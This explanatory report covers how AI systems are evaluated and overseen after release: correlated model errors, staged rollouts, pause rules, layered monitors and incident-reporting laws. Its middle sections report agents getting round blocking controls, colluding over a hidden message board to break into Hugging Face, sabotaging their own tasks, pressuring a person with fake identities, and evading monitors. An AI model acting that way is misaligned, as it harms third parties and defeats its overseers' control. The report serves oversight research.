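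Different models often make the same mistakes, so using different models helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

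Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated people would tend to pick them. The measure also shows only how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, so it can't be used to tell how often both fail on the same question. To estimate the chance that all 20 firms fail together, an assessor would need to give their systems the same cases and record which cases each system gets wrong.

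Comparing different models' errors can reveal dependencies that have not been made public. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A match that close would justify asking both suppliers whether the models have a common origin, though it does not prove that they do.

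Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for repeated tests, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. These are older models, but the result suggests that a company that uses one developer's model to check another's may catch fewer errors than it expects. A simple program that rejects any quotation without a unit would be a more independent check on the purchasing agent.

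Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been rejected because they were a poor fit for the job, rather than because the models shared an error.

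The results changed when each firm in the simulation had one place to fill and could keep making offers until it filled it. Applicants who found a job then did best, by their own preferences among firms, when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Firms did worse in that case than with any other way of using language models. A shared model can therefore harm employers and the people it rejects while benefiting the applicants it favours, so a single figure for the effect of shared models would hide these differences.

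### Effects with no untouched comparison group

A company can ask some of its customers to wait eight months for the purchasing agent and use them as a control group. Researchers can't do this with a labour market, because they can't ask half of it to delay using AI. By the time the effects are large enough to measure, almost every firm uses AI or competes with one that does, so few unaffected firms are left for comparison.

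Such competition can make even a careful comparison misleading. Suppose an insurer adopts AI, wins customers from a rival and hires 100 people, while the rival lays off 100. Total employment has not changed, but comparing the two firms' changes in headcount would suggest that AI created 200 jobs.

Analysts often compare current figures with an earlier trend. In November 2026, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

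This is good evidence that something has changed in white-collar hiring. The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. With 60 million such jobs at the start, for example, assuming growth of 0.8% a year instead of 1% would shrink a seven-year gap by almost 900,000. The trend also cannot show how much of the gap is due to AI. Employers that had hired too many people after the pandemic, or that faced higher interest rates, would also have stopped hiring before they dismissed anyone. The timing raises further doubt about AI's role, because ChatGPT was about five months old in April 2023 and few employers could have reorganised their work around it by then. AI could still explain much of what happened later.

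More detailed data could help show whether AI is the main cause of the fall in hiring. If it is, hiring should have fallen most in occupations whose tasks models can do, and the difference should have grown as the models improved. If hiring fell as much in offices where AI is of little use, other causes are more likely. Even a clear difference between occupations would not show AI's total effect, because people who cannot find work in one occupation look for it in another.

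The data also arrive late. Statistical agencies revise employment figures for months, and the effect on a graduate who misses out on a first job may take ten years to show in earnings. Researchers can record now which firms use AI, what they use it for and when they started, because they will not be able to reconstruct this reliably in 2036.

### Gradual disempowerment

The largest slow effect that researchers have proposed is that people lose influence over society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better, which gradually leaves economies, governments and cultures with less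 reason to serve people.

These effects can reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing laws, and a government funded by taxes on those companies depends less on taxing its citizens' wages. People could still vote and spend money, but with less effect. Each step could look sensible to whoever takes it, as with the purchasing agent's 2% price rises, and by the time people objected, they might lack the means to reverse the changes.

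One serious objection is that people can have influence without being needed. Pensioners contribute little labour, yet in many democracies they are among the best-protected groups because they vote. Norway remained a democracy when it grew rich on oil, even though producing the oil required the work of only a small part of its population. If AI systems faithfully do what people ask, citizens could also use them to follow legislation, organise and defend their interests better than they can now.

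These examples show that the outcome isn't inevitable. But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to grow old, and Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. Several other oil states have had the money to ignore their citizens and have done so. The incentive is real, but the argument doesn't establish how strong it is compared with law, habit and elections, which is partly an empirical question.

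Indicators can test it if researchers decide in advance what would count against the argument as well as for it.

| What to measure | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work, and ownership of the firms that gain from AI | Wages shrink as a share of income and ownership narrows | Wages shrink, but dividends or public payments reach most people |
| Laws on which most voters and the largest AI companies disagree | Voters win less often as governments rely less on taxes on wages | Voters win as often as before |
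| AI decisions that officials or managers try to reverse | Reversals become rarer or slower, or staff can no longer do the work | People still reverse decisions and can take over |

A fall in the share of income that goes to wages would not establish the argument by itself, since it has many causes and people can have political influence without wages. If the argument is right, governments should become less responsive sooner in countries where AI replaces labour sooner. The argument would be much weaker if responsiveness held steady for many years after wages had lost their importance. Researchers might need decades to find out, which is a problem if the change is hard to undo.

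Reversibility is easier to test now. The manufacturer can switch its agent off for a week each year and see whether its buyers can still get the right parts, on time and at a reasonable price.

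## Releasing in stages and learning from incidents

Suppose the new version of the purchasing agent has passed its tests and 200 customers are waiting for it. If the software company sends it to all of them at once, any failure the tests missed can reach every customer. The company could instead start with five customers, watch what happens, and add more only if nothing serious goes wrong.

Frontier developers release models in stages too, often starting with their own staff. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave its Astra model to a small group of organisations that it declined to name, and planned to widen access once it was confident the model would help defenders without too much potential for misuse.

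A small first stage can reveal only common failures. Five customers make about 200 purchases in four weeks, and even if none involves a serious error, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the 3/*n* rule. If twenty customers then make about 2,500 purchases over three months without a serious error, the upper bound falls to 0.12%. Across all 200 customers, that rate could still mean 120 serious errors a year. As with samples of downstream use, the first customers should differ in what they buy and where.

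The company also needs a rule for pausing. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a framework in which developers choose the triggers in advance and write down who must act on them. Suppose the company will tolerate one split order per 1,000 purchases, and its twenty customers together make 200 purchases a week. If it pauses after two split orders in one week, it will stop an agent that splits orders at the tolerated rate in about 2% of weeks. It will stop an agent that is ten times worse in 59% of weeks, so it will probably do so within two weeks. If it waits for five split orders in one week, it will stop the worse agent in only 5% of weeks.

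After a pause, the company finds out what happened, builds tests from the failure, changes the agent or its safeguards, and replays the situations that went wrong. Then it restores limited access before widening it again.

Releasing in stages works best when each version differs only slightly from the last. Robert Trager, a governance researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), doubted that the approach would suit OpenAI, because its new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. For example, a year without incidents with the old purchasing agent is weak evidence about a new one that keeps working three times as long when something blocks it.

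### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI went through the whole procedure in 2026 with a model that the public never used. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and in May OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model acted against its instructions in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught.

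In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share a result only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that prevented this. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, so a test designed around them would have had little reason to run for long after the model was first blocked.

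OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The result was harmless, but pausing the model could not make the result private again.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem. When a control blocked it, the model worked around the control and told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

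OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into evaluations. The software company could do the same after a customer's agent splits an order. It would keep the features that seem to matter (a spending limit, a broken machine and an absent buyer) and vary the part, the price and the wording, so that the agent cannot pass by recognising one scenario. It would also include cases in which three separate orders are legitimate, so that an agent that refuses every order fails.

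OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session so that the user can decide whether to continue. According to OpenAI, better results on the tests derived from the incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the most important evidence in its account, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

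OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The missed behaviour included exploring other machines without a good reason and issuing a command to stop every program the model was allowed to stop. That command did no damage only because it timed out, so calling it low-severity seems generous if severity includes what could easily have happened.

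OpenAI acknowledges that a replay may not repeat the original behaviour, because models vary from run to run and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the purchasing agent splits the order in 30% of replays, a single replay after a fix that does nothing still has a 70% chance of being clean, but the chance of ten clean replays in a row is only about 3%. The company should therefore replay each situation many times, with and without the fix.

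Replays in which nothing goes wrong also cannot test whether a monitor would catch a failure. Running the monitor on the stored record of the original incident avoids this problem, but cannot show what the agent would have done if it had been interrupted.

OpenAI restored limited access, and in its account of 20 July reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

### Test runs that affect one another

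The next day, OpenAI disclosed a worse incident. In cybersecurity tests earlier that month, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI already monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that those monitors did not run on these tests.

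OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this risked ruining their own task, and a tester who looked only at such an agent's score would have seen an ordinary failure.

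Agents joined this incident after reading what others were doing, so it is closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 independent violations, which would be strong evidence of a common tendency. A few agents refused to take part. A rate per agent from this incident would not predict how often an isolated agent attacks anyone. This kind of influence is one way that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe as a group.

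One run can also influence later runs. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a real person to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the person refused. One agent also left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the 9 affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 are not nine independent results. AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity.

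Testers can look for this influence by comparing agents run in environments with no trace of earlier runs with agents that start later in a shared environment. Clearing the shared environment once may not be enough. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board in early July while repairing a system. Its incident leaders did not realise at the time what the board was, and by 8 July agents had built another.

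Both incidents involved tasks that agents could not solve as intended. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, though some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed for the intended solution. Testers should remove tasks that are impossible by mistake but include a few impossible ones on purpose, with "stop and report the problem" as the right answer.

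Researchers disagree about what such incidents mean for ordinary use. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out that people had asked these systems to hack and placed them in permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research is more worried, because agents from several developers chose routes that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's later tests partly support Mitchell's point, because the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the released product's instructions and scaffold. But Hobbhahn's concern remains, because developers will keep testing models without those protections.

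### Fixing the failure or its cause

The AI commentator Zvi praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing the details, but argued that the response might not address the underlying problem. If a model looks for ways around whatever blocks its task, closing one gap leaves that tendency in place, and a more capable successor will find other gaps. On this view, learning from release can work if developers use incidents to find the underlying problem rather than only patching each new symptom, which would let the danger grow with the model's abilities.

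The Hugging Face investigation supports part of this criticism. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat and unauthorised communication both became more common while it trained a model that contributed to the attack. It has since changed its training to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It accepts that future incidents may look different, and prioritises techniques that work against unforeseen failures. These changes address a likely cause as well as the gaps the agents used.

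The results so far are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers asked it to. Some of the drop in flags might therefore be due to monitors missing misbehaviour, although Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests.

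In September, another model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, so the first round of fixes had not eliminated the behavior. But OpenAI noticed much sooner this time. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, eleven days had passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

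OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point where the real attack breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring of such behaviour.

The rule for pausing has become stricter. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release.

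These reviews can lead a developer to withhold a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, one reason was that the model did not stay well enough within its authorisation. The company's head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and not giving up too easily. The problem keeps returning partly because the persistence that customers want from an agent also leads it to bypass restrictions.

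Developers could test Zvi's criticism by setting aside some kinds of incident and training only on the others. Suppose the violation rate starts at 20% for every kind. If it falls to 2% for the kinds used in training but only to 18% for the rest, the developer has patched symptoms. If it falls to 5% for the rest, the developer has probably changed something more general. Once developers train on the incidents they set aside, they need new ones for the next test.

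### Finding rare harm among millions of runs

Monitoring after release has a problem that small tests can hide. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful. A detector catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it gives these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct. The detector is still useful, because it narrows a million runs to about ten thousand while missing only five harmful ones. But if a company paused work at every flag, more than 99% of the pauses would be mistaken.

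A second check with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged runs, would leave about 90 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones. A third would leave about 86 harmful runs and one harmless one. These figures hold only if the checks make independent errors, which is one reason to follow Anderson's advice to monitor agents with different models, ideally from a different family.

OpenAI's system uses similar layers. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, describes a cheap first screen that allows many false alarms, followed by more expensive reviewers that see more of the record. OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the runs that the first does not flag, to help find what the screen misses. In the example above, the screen misses five harmful runs per million, so a 5% sample would catch only about one missed run in every four million runs screened. OpenAI estimates that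 its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

A small number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitors cover the right activity. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. The Hugging Face incident happened four months later, in tests that OpenAI was not monitoring in this way.

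### Studying use without reading conversations

A detector looks for harms that somebody has already described. Anthropic's tool Clio can find patterns that nobody was looking for, without showing staff individual conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. The tool drops groups so small that they might identify someone, and analysts see the summaries of the rest.

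This protection makes rare problems harder to see. If 100 harmful conversations in a million are alike, they may form a visible group, but if there are two each of fifty different kinds, they will probably be placed in larger groups or fall below the minimum size. A summary such as "help with supplier negotiations" also wouldn't show whether the agent had lied to the supplier.

Usage analysis is better at showing how people's habits change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to examine millions of interactions with agents. In the longest sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Experienced users were more likely to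 approve actions automatically, but also more likely to interrupt the agent.

An assessor can use this to keep tests realistic. A test based on 25-minute sessions would have been out of date within three months, even without a new model. But session length does not show whether the work was safe, and an interruption could mean either careful supervision or an agent that had gone wrong.

Developers can also search past conversations for signs of problems. Where users' settings allow it, OpenAI has models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens and then assess whether ChatGPT caused the change. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain departures from the company's rules for its models. Doubling a rate of 1 in 10,000 still leaves 9,998 of every 10,000 such conversations with no departure, so a worsening mood is only a starting point for investigation. This method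 will also miss harmful conversations that users enjoy, such as the disempowering ones that Sharma and colleagues found users rated highly.

### Incident databases and mandatory reports

Outsiders learn about failures mainly from public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, and from what developers publish. Laws now also require some reports to governments. The EU deadlines below come from the Safety and Security Chapter of its Code of Practice, which details the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. The California column describes SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, as passed in 2025.

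| | Public databases | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, often from news stories | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Editors accept the case | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Injury or death from loss of control or stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer |
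| First deadline | None | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Who can read it | Everyone | Mainly the EU's AI Office | State officials; the public gets anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

Incident databases can be heavily biased towards publicised failures. Suppose purchasing agents cause 1,000 wrong payments and 10 injuries in a year, and journalists report 2 of the payments and 5 of the injuries. Injuries would then make up 71% of the database but only 1% of the actual cases. Entries might also increase only because journalists had become more interested.

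Mandatory reports do not depend on publicity, but they leave out most near misses. OpenAI's long-running model injured nobody and told its user what it was doing, so California's law would probably not have required a report. The law covers a model deceiving its developer only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. In the EU, the break-in at Hugging Face looks more like a reportable breach, though it is less clear how the rules apply to a model its developer uses only internally.

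The deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using the message board, but the people who later led the response did not understand what this meant. A company that monitors less will find fewer incidents to report, so regulators should not treat a short list as proof of safety. They would need to know how many runs each company monitored, and how closely.

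Before comparing incidents across companies, or even across two documents from one company, an outsider also has to check that their definitions match. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, uses computing thresholds set by law. Its older Preparedness Framework does not depend on these thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

### What outsiders still cannot see

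The Hugging Face investigation gave outsiders unusually good access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues state that this did not affect anything important to their conclusions, except where noted.

But they mostly examined one week. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned fixes. Their report is therefore good independent evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether the new safeguards work.

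For most incidents, outsiders have only the developer's account. They cannot see how many situations OpenAI replayed with its long-running model, how often the misbehaviour recurred, or what share the monitor caught. They also cannot see how many similar failures other developers noticed but did not disclose. The software company knows even less about its model's developer, unless its contract requires the developer to disclose such failures.
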